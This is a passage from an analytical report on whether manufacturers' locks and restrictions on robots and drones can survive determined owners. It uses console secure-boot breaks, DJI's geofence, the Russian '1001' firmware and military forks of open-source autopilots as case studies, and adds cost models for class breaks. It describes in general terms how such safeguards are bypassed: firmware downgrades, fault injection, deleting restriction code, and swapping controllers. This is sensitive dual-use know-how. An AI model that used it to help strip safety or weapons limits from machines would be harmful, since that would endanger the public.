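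| Xbox (2001) | A researcher read the hidden boot code as it passed between chips | About 1 |
| Xbox 360 (2005) | Fault injection | 6 |
| PlayStation 3 (2006) | Researchers calculated the signing key | 4 |
| Xbox One (2013) | Fault injection | 12 |
| Switch (2017) | Boot-code bug | 1 |

Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that the owner would attack it with tools. Chen explained that the company built a custom chip with the processor maker AMD, and that the console treats all data from its flash storage, hard drive and even working memory as untrustworthy. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* lists further protections. The boot ROM contains only about 19 kilobytes of code, which Microsoft reviewed heavily. The code requires two signatures of different types and runs with random delays, which make it harder to time an attack. The usual debug ports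 are disabled.

In 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's secure boot with fault injection. The attack needs two disturbances in the same start-up, and each works roughly one time in 100, so both succeed in about one start-up in 10,000. Finding reliable settings took millions of restarts. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), an attacker can load unsigned code at every level, and Microsoft cannot patch the flaw. But TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes the method as limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use.

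The twelve-year figure applies to the boot ROM. Some of the console's other defences fell earlier, since researchers had already published a way into one of its operating systems in 2024. Even so, the Xbox One is strong evidence against the common view that owners always break a device's locks quickly. A robot model might be on sale for four or five years, and a lock that held for twelve would outlast that period.

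A robot maker would have difficulty matching this, mainly because of scale. Suppose a custom security chip costs $20 million to design (an invented figure). Spread over 50 million consoles, that is 40 cents each. Unitree sold about 39,000 robots from 2023 to 2025, and the same chip would have added more than $500 to the cost of each, about a third of the price of a Go2. A small maker will almost certainly use an off-the-shelf chip instead and rely on its boot ROM being sound.

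Console makers also have leverage over their customers that robot makers lack. Owners who modify a PlayStation 4 lose access to Sony's online network, which many players want to keep, while a robot dog can still walk offline.

Microsoft also gave hobbyists less reason to attack the console. The Xbox One has a developer mode, in which owners can run their own programs without breaking the lock. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo suggest that this may delay attacks, since one motive of console hackers is the freedom to use their own hardware and software. Robot makers could do something similar by leaving the planning computer open to the owner's programs while locking the computers that control the legs. This might satisfy most of the universities and hobbyists who would otherwise try to break the lock, but probably not if the weapons restriction kept stopping their robots by mistake.

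Console locks and weapons restrictions differ most in what counts as success. According to the Waterloo slides, a break does less economic harm if it comes late or requires extra hardware. A console maker can tolerate a few thousand modified consoles because nearly everyone else keeps buying games. A weapons restriction has to be judged by whether it holds on the few robots whose owners badly want to remove it, and those owners may be willing to buy the extra hardware.

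### The cost of a class break

A class break is a method that, once found, defeats the lock on every device of the same model at little further cost. The PlayStation 3's signing key led to one, because a program signed with it would run on any console that trusted the key. To see how much this matters, suppose the first break costs F, each further installation costs m, and people unlock n devices:

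Cost per device = F/n + m

Suppose that finding a way to break the lock costs $200,000 in skilled labour and equipment (all figures here are invented). Unlocking each robot then costs $20 if the owner needs only a download and a cable, or $800 if somebody has to open the robot and fit an extra chip.

| Robots unlocked (n) | Cost per robot, m = $20 | Cost per robot, m = $800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,020 | $200,800 |
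| 10 | $20,020 | $20,800 |
| 100 | $2,020 | $2,800 |
| 1,000 | $220 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | $40 | $820 |

F is almost the whole cost of attacking a few robots, but m dominates as the number grows. A vendor that expects a break to spread should therefore try to raise m as well as F. Giving every robot its own secret keys raises m, because keys extracted from one robot are useless on the next. The shared keys in the Go2 and the G1 keep m low. Fault injection tends to have a high m, because altered firmware still fails the check unless the attacker disturbs the chip. The attacker usually has to repeat this at every start-up, which in practice means leaving extra hardware inside the robot.

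The formula also shows when an organised group would have a financial reason to break the lock. Suppose the group could get a similar unrestricted robot, either from another maker or by building one, for an extra cost of A per robot. Breaking the lock is cheaper only if F/n + m is less than A, so n must be greater than F/(A − m). If A is $3,000 and m is $800, n must be greater than 200,000/2,200, or about 91 robots. A group that wants ten armed robots would choose the alternative, so the lock would keep it from using that maker's robots but not from arming itself.

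This calculation assumes that the group pays for the break itself. Often it won't have to, because a hobbyist may already have published one, as happened with DJI's drones. Everyone who comes later pays only m, and at $20 even a casual buyer might do it. If the flaw is in ordinary firmware, the vendor can fix it with a software update, but only on robots whose owners install the update. If the flaw is in the boot ROM, the vendor has to wait for the next hardware revision.

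### What AI changes for attackers

Most of F pays for skilled work, such as reading firmware without its source code, decoding undocumented messages and searching for mistakes. AI systems now do much of this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from the premise that AI can easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. Mayoral-Vilches cites a US government competition that ended in August 2025, in which AI systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and 18 real ones that were previously unknown, at roughly $152 per task.

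AI also helps owners who are not security experts. In February 2026, The Verge reported that the owner of a DJI Romo robot vacuum had used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The owner wanted to steer it with a games controller, but the resulting program could also reach thousands of other people's vacuums. The flaw that allowed this was on DJI's servers, so the company could correct it, but the owner would control whether a similar flaw inside a robot was fixed.

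Some console failures involved no crash or obvious error. The Xbox 360 ran an old version of its software and trusted an unchecked chip because its designers had left those routes open. Programmers call such mistakes logic bugs, meaning that the software runs normally but breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely find them because most look for crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find them and found that the simplest methods worked best. If this also holds for start-up code, an attacker may not need an elaborate system to search for a forgotten way to load an older version.

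In the example above, suppose AI cuts the cost of the first break from $200,000 to $20,000. Breaking the lock then becomes worthwhile at about 10 robots instead of 91 (20,000/2,200 ≈ 9.1). AI may also lower m, by adapting a published method to a new firmware version or guiding a beginner through the installation. That would narrow the gap between the casual buyer and the skilled hobbyist.

AI probably helps less with fault injection. It can write the control software and look for patterns in the measurements. But the attack on the Xbox One took up to millions of restarts of a console with custom equipment attached. Better reasoning can reduce that number, but an attacker would still need the console and the equipment.

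### What AI changes for vendors

Vendors can use the same agents to find flaws before attackers do. Mayoral-Vilches argues that robots also need an AI defender running all the time. In controlled evaluations without one, the attacking agent completed 79% of its objectives against the G1 and 75% against the mower. With a defensive product called the Robot Immune System installed, these figures fell to 14% and 8%, and the agent never gained administrative or safety-critical control. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which makes the product, and describes the published response times, under 8 seconds on the G1 and under 12 on the mower, as illustrative.

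These results may well hold up, but they concern intruders. The defender is software on the robot, and it works because the owner wants it there. An owner who wants to remove a weapons restriction can try to uninstall the defender first, so the defender would need a lock that the owner can't open.

Mayoral-Vilches also argues that a product can pass every test on the day it goes on sale and become easy to attack later, without changing, because the tools for finding flaws have improved. This argument applies more directly to secure boot. The problem is serious for a boot ROM because the vendor can search its code only with the AI available before the chip goes into production, while owners can search it with every better model that comes out for as long as the robots last.

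A mathematical proof doesn't age in this way. If someone proves that a piece of code can never make a certain kind of mistake, no later model will find that mistake in it. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. In the project Anthropic announced in October 2026, its AI model Claude wrote them for compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found some long-standing bugs while doing so. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for inputs of up to 64 megabytes.

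Boot ROMs look like good candidates for formal verification because they are small. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, gives a figure of roughly 600,000 lines of proof for a program of about 18,000 instructions. The Xbox One's boot ROM has 19 kilobytes of code, which is at most about 10,000 instructions at two or four bytes each. The flaw in the Switch's boot ROM was a memory error, the kind of mistake that such proofs rule out, so a proof before production might have prevented it.

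Formal proofs would not have prevented most of the other console failures. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model of the system and its own specification. Sony's signing software could have been free of memory errors and still have reused its random number, unless the specification required the number to change. Nor would a proof cover an unchecked management chip that the specification leaves out. Fault injection breaks the model, because a proof about software assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. Designers can add redundant checks and try to prove that skipping any single instruction does no harm, but the attack that broke the Xbox One used two faults in one start-up.

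Vendors would also have to prove that much more than the boot ROM is correct. The walking program, radio software and payload interface contain far more code, and an owner needs only one exploitable bug in a part that can influence the motors. For a robot like the Go2 that Huang and colleagues tested, the easiest improvement is still to enforce the signature check.

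## DJI's flight restrictions and the firmware that removed them

The largest documented test of vendor restrictions on a robot with both civilian and military uses involves drones. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, began building no-fly zones into its firmware in 2013. Hobbyists removed them, then volunteers working for the Russian army did so on a much larger scale, and finally DJI itself withdrew them in the US and Europe.

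These limits restricted where and how a DJI drone could fly, whatever it was carrying. DJI did not design them to keep weapons off its drones, but like a weapons restriction, they had to keep working on a machine that someone else owned.

### How the geofence worked

*Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) reports that DJI's geofence checked the drone's GPS position against a stored map of no-fly zones. When the drone was near a zone, the app warned the pilot, and the drone would not fly in. Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that a drone inside a zone would not take off, and one that reached the edge from outside slowed down and hovered. If a drone did get in, it landed by itself, and the pilot could only steer it sideways on the way down.

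The zones typically covered airports, prisons, military bases and power plants, and DJI could add new ones quickly. On January 26, 2015, a DJI Phantom crashed on the White House grounds. DJI responded by disabling flights over Washington, as Fortune reported two days later in *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash* (2015). That November, DJI announced temporary zones for events such as forest fires. These were less dependable because a new zone took effect only if the pilot had downloaded it before the flight.

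Some pilots had good reasons to fly in restricted areas, such as inspecting their own airline's planes. They could unlock some zones with a verified account, which required a phone number and a credit card. Unlocking other zones required an application, which DJI's staff reviewed by hand. A Colorado state web page, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, gives police and fire services a model letter for these applications, to print on official letterhead.

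The firmware also limited the drone's height, speed and distance from the pilot. *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023) examines DroneID, a radio signal that DJI's drones broadcast. The signal gives the positions of both the drone and its operator, so police with a suitable receiver can find a reckless pilot.

### Bypasses for $200

DRONELIFE (2017) reported that many pilots resented that DJI still controlled their flights after they had bought the drone. A Russian company called CopterSafe charged them about $200 on average for modified software and hardware that removed the no-fly zones and the height and speed limits. IBTimes UK describes one of the company's videos, in which a DJI Mavic climbs at 22 miles per hour instead of the usual 7 and passes 2,000 feet, above DJI's limit of 1,600. Other hobbyists worked out their own methods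 and shared them in social media groups.

DJI responded with new firmware. SiliconANGLE's *DJI updates drone software to prevent flight restriction hacking* (2017) covered an update in early July, and on August 1 DJI said it had fixed the reported problems on all its drones. The company also warned that modified drones might fly unstably and that its warranty would not cover the damage.

This had little effect on the people it was aimed at. One of them told Murison (*DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo*, 2017) that the group was "swapping out firmware versions like underwear day by day". Older versions were widely available, and anyone who reinstalled one could keep evading the flight restrictions. DJI's drones evidently had no effective version counter to block these downgrades.

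A casual buyer could therefore remove DJI's limits for about $200, a low price per device that a class break makes possible. Few of these customers seem to have been interested in weapons. Murison describes hackers who enjoyed the challenge or were protesting DJI's control, and CopterSafe advised its customers to obey local law.

### The 1001 firmware

The war in Ukraine gave people a much stronger reason to remove the limits. Both armies use DJI's small quadcopters to scout and to drop grenades. DJI opposes military use of its drones and stopped selling them to Russia and Ukraine in 2022. However, The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* notes that both sides typically get them through third parties and then reprogram them. DJI's sales ban had the same weakness as Unitree's terms of sale.

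In July 2023, a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front opened a Telegram channel. A few weeks later, it presented "1001", a modified firmware for DJI's Mavic 3. According to Oleg Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, the firmware removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, switched off the DroneID signal, and let the drone fly without GPS. Flying without GPS protects the drone against spoofing, which uses fake satellite signals to give it a false position. The Record reports that the firmware also allowed higher-capacity batteries.

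Nothing on this list concerns releasing a weapon, because DJI's firmware had no rule against carrying one. Human Rights Watch reproduces an image, posted in August 2024 by a Russian military-affiliated Telegram channel, of someone attaching a munition to a hovering Mavic. A drone with DJI's original firmware could have carried the same munition. The 1001 firmware helped mainly by making the drone harder to find and disrupt.

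Some of DJI's safety features became dangerous to users in war. DroneID helps police find reckless pilots, but at the front it could show the enemy where the operator is. An enemy could also, in principle, use the geofence to make a drone land by faking its position so that it appeared to be over an airport. Soldiers would have wanted to remove both features even from drones they never meant to arm.

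Some evidence suggests that modified firmware helps drones withstand jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in communications and electronic warfare, told 112.ua that Mavic-type drones used to fail often under jamming. He said that with new firmware they can climb until the operator regains control, and some now last for months. The article does not say whether this firmware was 1001.

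### How many drones?

All the figures for 1001 come from its developers or from the network that installs it.

| Date of claim | Claimed total | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Over 90,000 | About 250 a day since July 2023 |
| August 16, 2024 | 100,000 | |
| March 2, 2025 | 200,000 | About 500 a day since the previous claim |
| Late May 2025 | 250,000 | About 560 a day since the previous claim |

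The developers also said in August 2024 that more than 400 service centres were installing the firmware, most of them in the war zone. DroneXL reports that experts such as Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology, doubted the 90,000 figure, and that nobody can verify it independently. Shakirov finds the numbers plausible. At 500 drones a day, each of 400 centres would need to modify only one or two.

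This calculation shows that the network could have done the work, but not that it did. A volunteer group that depends on public support has a reason to exaggerate, and it is unclear how many of the modified drones ever carried a weapon. But the scale would matter even if the claims were greatly exaggerated. A tenth of the latest claimed total would be 25,000 drones, about three-quarters as many as the four-legged robots Unitree sold from 2023 to 2025.

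The developers also adapted 1001 to DJI's new official firmware and to more models, including a specialised Mavic with a multispectral camera that soldiers had asked for. By July 2025 they had reached version 53, an average of roughly one version every two weeks. DJI could still change its software, but the developers were organised and ready to modify each new release.

### The hackers' own restrictions

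The developers of 1001, the firmware that removed DJI's restrictions, controlled its distribution. They never released it for download. A soldier who wanted it had to take the drone to a service centre, where staff installed it from a special laptop that the group called a terminal. Shakirov thinks the group wanted to keep 1001 away from civilians and the Ukrainian army.

A robot maker that let only governments arm its machines would face much the same problem. The group dealt with it by keeping control of the installation tools, which is stricter than offering a download that checks the user's account. This may not have worked completely, since Shakirov mentions occasional reports that a version had leaked.

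According to Shakirov, nobody could return a drone to its original state once it had 1001, so DJI could not restore the limits with an update, even if the owner wanted them back. A soldier who took such a drone home after the war could fly it over an airport, and it would not broadcast who was flying it.

The terminals let the group control its firmware, but they also exposed it to attack. In July 2025, attackers broke into the group's servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and shut the servers down. The developers said that the firmware was intact, but they told the service centres to stop using the terminals in case the attackers could still reach them, which halted installation across the network. Shakirov estimated that, if the group's figures were right, each day of the pause would prevent 500 to 560 modifications, though 1001 was not the only modified firmware available.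 Nobody had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote, but Ukrainian intelligence was an obvious suspect.

Defence Intelligence of Ukraine had already claimed a similar attack in February 2024. Its *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024) announced that its specialists had disrupted software that Russian forces used to re-flash DJI drones. Kyiv Post reported that the Russian military had lost access to its drones as a result. Shakirov describes a smaller effect, in which users could not update their drone controllers. Shakirov's account is probably closer to the truth, because the bigger claim came from the attackers.

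The 2025 attack did not affect drones that already had the 1001 firmware, because they did not need the terminals. Similarly, withholding updates from a misbehaving customer would not change the software on robots the customer already had.

### DJI removes its no-fly zones

On January 13, 2025, DJI began replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace (DJI, 2025). The pilot now sees an alert and can dismiss it by ticking a box to accept responsibility (DroneXL, 2025). DJI had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

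The change came as a map update that owners had to go online and accept. Owners may refuse an update that adds a restriction, though few would refuse to have one removed.

DJI argued that the operator of an aircraft is responsible for obeying the law, and that no regulator had required geofencing in the decade since DJI introduced it. Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, pointed out in an interview summarised by DroneXL (2025) that a Cessna does not stop its pilot from entering restricted airspace. Welsh also said the geofence "was never going to stop a bad actor", since there were several ways around it.

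The geofence had also delayed lawful flights, which is the false-alarm problem in practice. Welsh said that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so a roof inspection could need approval first from the FAA and then from DJI. The FAA's and DJI's maps did not always match. DJI kept staff on duty around the clock to handle unlocking requests, though Welsh said that saving money was not a main reason for the change. Wayne Baker, who works with emergency services for DJI, described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when there was no time to sort out permissions. DJI knew of no case in which such a delay had led to a death.

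DJI's argument that the system had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool" is unconvincing. A system that prevents a drone from taking off, or lands it against the pilot's wishes, is enforcing a rule. Murison had already complained in 2017 that DJI tended to describe the geofence as merely advisory.

DJI also said enforcement had become easier because US drones must now broadcast their identity under a scheme called Remote ID. But Commercial UAV News reported that only 50% of drones complied as of April 2025, and that the signal reaches only about a mile. A receiver also can't detect a drone until it is in the air, whereas the geofence could prevent the flight.

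Brendan Schulman, who was DJI's head of global policy before taking a similar job at Boston Dynamics, criticized the change. He called it "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy", particularly for pilots who know little about airspace rules. In posts quoted in The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*, he said there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had made flying safer, but the quoted passages include no figures. Experts cited in The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports* suggested that regulators consider requiring every manufacturer to use geofencing.

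Critics also pointed out that the change came days after a DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. Hunterbrook Media cited the collision as an example of the danger of drones without a geofence. But Jim Moore of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association noted that the plane seems to have stayed outside that day's temporary no-fly zones, so a geofence might not have prevented the collision.

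DJI enforced the geofence for more than a decade and then chose to stop; hackers did not bring about the change. The company had been paying for the staff and dealing with the complaints, while much of the benefit went to airports, prisons and airline passengers. A robot maker that voluntarily restricted weapons would have similar incentives, especially if the restriction often stopped innocent customers.

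DJI could drop the geofence on its own because no U.S. law required it. In 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed making geofencing mandatory on every drone sold in America, but the legislation stalled. In 2025, the FAA confirmed that it still did not require geofencing.

### Did the geofence stop careless pilots?

DJI's geofence was better at stopping careless pilots than hostile ones. Someone who didn't know that a nearby hospital had a helicopter pad, or that the president was in town, wouldn't buy a $200 bypass to fly there. Even if that pilot ignored the warning, the geofence kept the drone on the ground.

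ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), a study by several universities for the FAA, predicted that withdrawing the geofence would probably lead to more flights near airports, prisons and other protected places. The study could not test this because its data collection ended before the change. The FAA's counts of reported drone sightings near airports offer a rough test. The first two figures below come from Drone Industry Review (2025), and the rest come from Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026).

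| Quarter | Reported sightings near US airports | DJI's no-fly zones |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 327 | In place |
| January to March 2025 | 411 | Withdrawn from January 13 |
| April to June 2025 | 617 | Withdrawn |
| January to March 2026 | 320 | Withdrawn |
| April to June 2026 | 601 | Withdrawn |

Sightings rise in warm weather, so only the same quarters of different years are comparable. The first quarter of 2025 had 26% more sightings than the first quarter of 2024. This is only weak support for ASSURE's prediction, because the geofence was still in place for the first 12 days of the quarter, some owners would have taken longer to install the update, and the public was unusually alert to drones. US agencies had received more than 5,000 reports of alleged drones within a few weeks in late 2024, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy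 theories*. In the first quarter of 2026, with the geofence still gone, sightings were slightly below their level in the same quarter of 2024.

If the geofence had been preventing a large share of airport incursions, removing it should probably have caused a lasting rise, and these figures don't show one. They can't rule out a smaller effect, because they depend on people noticing drones and reporting them. ASSURE compared reported sightings with drone signals around three smaller airports and found that the locations with the most drone traffic did not clearly predict where people reported drones. The three areas had only 28 reported sightings in total over about ten years.

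Radio receivers provide better data, but they don't allow a clean comparison. The FAA divides the airspace around airports into squares and sets a height for each, above which pilots cannot get quick automatic approval. DroneXL (2026) describes a follow-up study, with receivers at 64 locations and data up to November 2025, in which 58% of flights in these areas went above the set height. DroneXL comments that DJI's geofence "used to prevent exactly these kinds of incursions".

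The earlier study makes that doubtful. While the geofence was still in place, ASSURE found that 26% of such flights in Terre Haute, Indiana, and 48% in Daytona Beach, Florida, exceeded the set height. Some of these pilots may have had another kind of permission. DJI's geofence also used a different map from the FAA's, so it was never a precise check on these heights. The figure in the follow-up could be higher because DJI withdrew the geofence or because of the locations chosen.

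ASSURE also recorded at least one suspicious flight over the kind of site DJI's zones usually protected. A drone took off near a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute and flew over a federal prison and then a county jail. The study does not give the drone's make, so it may not have been a DJI model, or its pilot may have unlocked the zone.

DJI says there was "no evidence of increased risk" in the European Union after it made the same change there, but it does not give supporting data. The most useful figure would be the number of take-offs the geofence blocked, which DJI does not seem to have published. Even that figure would include both harmless flights, such as a roofer's near an airport, and dangerous ones, such as a beginner's across a runway.

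## Open-source control software and replacement controllers

The people who removed DJI's limits had to figure out how closed firmware worked and keep up with every new version. Much of the software that controls drones and robots is open source, so its users can read the code and change it. If a robot's computer is well locked, its owner may also be able to connect the motors to a different one.

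### Deleting a restriction in a fork

In open-source control software, a restriction is a visible piece of code. A speed limit might look like this invented example:

```
speed = speed_the_operator_asked_for()
if speed > MAX_SPEED:
    speed = MAX_SPEED
set_wheel_speed(speed)
```

The second and third lines are the whole restriction. Anyone who forks the program can delete them, rebuild it and install the result. A weapons rule would need more code to read sensors and interpret the readings. But the program must still contain a line that stops the robot, and a programmer can find it.

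The fork can also keep up with official updates. Most software projects use version-control tools, which compare the fork and the latest official release with the last version they had in common. If the official developers have changed 5,000 lines and the fork has only deleted two, the tool can usually combine the changes automatically. A person has to resolve conflicts only where both sides changed the same lines. The official developers could cause such conflicts on purpose by rewriting the restriction in every release, but each rewrite would also be public and would make the program harder for everyone to maintain.

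The war in Ukraine has produced many forks of this kind. In the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, a Swedish master sergeant writes that most drones on both sides rely on open-source programs such as Betaflight and ELRS. Betaflight stabilises small, fast drones that the pilot flies through a video link, and ELRS runs the radio link between the pilot's controls and the drone. The standard version of ELRS limits the radio to frequencies that suit peacetime regulations. In 2024, a Russian group that had started by collecting donations for soldiers began developing a fork that offers many more frequencies.

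The group also changed a safety feature that normally stops a drone's motors within seconds of losing its signal. Ukrainian operators had learned to fake the pilot's signal and switch the motors off in mid-air, so the fork extended the delay and disabled the off command during flight. Legitimate pilots then couldn't switch off the motors either, and some people got hurt.

The group has since developed a fork of Betaflight too. The sergeant counts at least 25 builds on the Russian side, about four of which were updated regularly during 2025. Some updates came out every two weeks, with changes that soldiers seem to have asked for. ELRS's frequency range is a radio limit, but a weapons restriction in the same source code would have been just as easy to delete.

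### Connecting the motors to another computer

Secure boot protects only the computer that runs it. If a robot's motors and sensors accept commands from any circuit board, the owner can replace that computer without having to defeat its secure boot.

The replacement controller can also be much less capable than the original. An owner who swaps the computer may lose the phone app, obstacle avoidance and the warranty, but a robot carrying an independent payload only needs to walk, turn and stop.

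Replacing the autopilot (the software and circuit board that stabilise and steer a drone or vehicle) is easiest on drones that hobbyists build from parts, because the motors, their drivers and the autopilot are separate components with common connections. Every quadcopter also balances in much the same way, by measuring its tilt and speeding up the motors on the low side, so an open-source autopilot needs only a description of the frame and some tuning. ArduPilot, the best known, supports multicopters, helicopters, planes, boats, submarines and ground rovers.

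Replacing the controller is harder in a factory-built drone such as a DJI Mavic, because its camera, radio and motor electronics are tightly integrated. This may be why the developers of 1001 modified DJI's firmware instead of replacing the hardware. Another option is to add a computer. The American-German company Auterion sells kits that, according to DRONELIFE, turn manually flown drones into autonomous weapons that can follow a moving target up to a kilometre away.

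Wheeled robots are also easy to convert, since most stay upright without software to balance them. The National Interest's *Meet the Army's Rugged Off-Road Robot Vehicles* describes a US Army centre's standard kit of software and sensors, which lets wheeled and tracked vehicles drive off-road without a crew. If engineers can fit a controller to a truck designed for a human driver, a lock on a delivery robot's own computer is unlikely to delay them for long.

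A robot dog has to keep its balance, which means coordinating twelve joints many times a second. Engineers used to need a detailed mathematical model of the robot and years of experience to write a walking controller. Many now train one in simulation. A neural network receives the robot's joint angles, its tilt and the direction it should go, and outputs a target angle for each joint, typically about 50 times a second. The motor controllers then apply a simple rule:

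Torque = kp × (target angle − actual angle) − kd × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot. At first the network's targets are nearly random and the simulated robot falls over. A training program rewards the network when the robot moves as instructed and stays upright, and adjusts the network over millions of attempts. The program also varies the floor's grip and the robot's weight, so that the finished network can control a real robot that differs from the simulated one. This variation also makes the robot better at carrying loads of any kind.

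Training a walking controller no longer takes long. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) describes simulating thousands of robots at once on a single graphics card. A controller for ANYbotics' four-legged ANYmal learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about twenty. The researchers published their code, and Unitree now publishes training code for the Go2 and the G1.

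A trained controller works only on robots with much the same body and motors, so a new robot model needs new training. But once someone has trained and published a controller for a popular robot, other owners can download it.

Most of this work relies on a vendor interface that lets customers command the joints. If the vendor closes that interface, as Boston Dynamics does on Spot for customers without the special licence, a walking controller alone isn't enough. The owner would also have to wire a new computer to the motor controllers and work out which messages they accept. AI tools speed up that decoding, but someone still has to open the robot and risk damaging it.

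Humanoids are harder still because they have two feet, a high centre of mass and usually more than twenty joints, and a fall can break expensive parts. The same training methods work on them, but using the hands for a task is much harder than walking.

The estimates below are rough and assume the motors accept commands from any board. The last two rows are closer to guesses, because there are few detailed public accounts of people replacing the whole computer in a commercial robot dog or humanoid.

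| Machine | What a new controller has to do | Software already public | Effort for a skilled hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone built from parts | Balance the thrust of four motors | Complete autopilots | Hours to days |
| Wheeled robot | Turn the wheels at chosen speeds | Complete autopilots and ROS navigation software | Days to weeks |
| Robot dog | Keep its balance with twelve joints | Training code and some trained controllers | Weeks to months |
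| Humanoid | Keep its balance on two feet with twenty or more joints | Training code and fewer trained controllers | Months, probably for a team |

Replacing the controller is often the cheapest way around a good firmware lock on a drone or wheeled robot. A lock on a legged robot could still deter a hobbyist for some time, especially if the vendor also pairs each motor with one signed controller.

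### Military users and the maintainers' responses

In Operation Spider's Web on June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service used drones to attack air bases deep inside Russia. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says that the drones navigated with ArduPilot and could continue along their paths autonomously. According to *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025), President Zelensky reportedly suggested that the attack damaged up to 40 bombers, while US officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed 10.

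ArduPilot's founders were surprised to see their software used in a massive Ukrainian drone attack. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes a comment by Chris Anderson, one of its creators: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." Another co-creator, Jason Short, said he had "just wanted to make flying robots".

The project had adopted a rule against weapons seven years earlier. In its code of conduct, ArduPilot (2018) has its developers pledge to "not knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot". They may not test armed vehicles that run the code or change it to support weapons, even when they aren't representing the project. The maintainers can reject a contribution or ban a contributor. The code of conduct binds only people who join the development team, so it doesn't apply to an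 army that downloads the program.

In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, someone replying on behalf of the ArduPilot team acknowledged that people use the software as a weapon in "numerous" conflicts, and said the team can do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses. They added that there can be little difference between search-and-rescue equipment and armed versions. Another participant had always "cringed a bit" at ArduPilot's support for dropping bags of flour and fruit, because the same calculation works for a bomb. If the developers removed that feature, rescue teams would lose it, while others could keep it in a fork.

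The Dronecode Foundation, the organisation behind the other leading open-source autopilot, PX4, has moved in the opposite direction. In May 2026, its *MAVLink-M Work Group Announcement* (2026) introduced a military extension of MAVLink, the message format that many drones, payloads and ground stations use to communicate. According to the foundation's *Kicking Off the New MAVLink Military Working Group in Washington, D.C*, the early plans include messages for targeting and for arming payloads. PX4's creator, Lorenz Meier, later founded Auterion, which makes the strike kits.

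The foundation's main reason for the extension is to prevent incompatible forks, because companies had begun adding their own military messages to MAVLink. The foundation's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) reports that engineers from 14 companies completed seven working integrations at a two-day event in July. The extension remains compatible with civilian MAVLink, which runs on more than a million vehicles.

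A standard message for arming a payload would make one kind of weapon easier to recognise, and a vendor could program its civilian drones to block such messages. But someone who wanted to arm a drone could use an ordinary civilian release message instead, or give the payload its own radio.

ROS has reached weapons less directly, through military software built on it. The U.S. Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) describes ROS-M, a collection of software for military robots that builds on ROS. *Annually released, government-owned autonomous software plays key role in student competition*, also from the Army, says the Army's driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel, builds on ROS-M. MilitarySpot's *Marines Adopt Army Autonomous Software for ROGUE Vehicles* (2021) reports that the kernel supports an unmanned Marine Corps vehicle that carries an anti-ship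 missile launcher.

Open Robotics opposes such uses. When it signed the 2022 letter, it said that it would not use "our technical expertise or labor" to directly assist people who build armed robots, and it urged ROS users to work with their local lawmakers. But it admitted that its permissive licences make limiting such uses "difficult, if not impossible". Betaflight's maintainers don't seem to have commented publicly on the military forks of their program.

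ArduPilot's developers and Open Robotics can thus withhold their help but not their code. Their help is still useful, particularly to a small group fixing an unusual fault, but less so now that AI assistants can explain unfamiliar programs.

Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-source organisation OpenUK, thinks maintainers shouldn't try to control how people use their software. She told Hamill that open-source licences don't restrict who uses the software or why, and that any such limits are a matter for lawmakers. In her view, restricting open source because of drone attacks would be like banning knives after a stabbing. The comparison works for general-purpose code such as an operating system, but less well for a program written to aim a weapon, which has few peaceful uses.

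### What the licences allow

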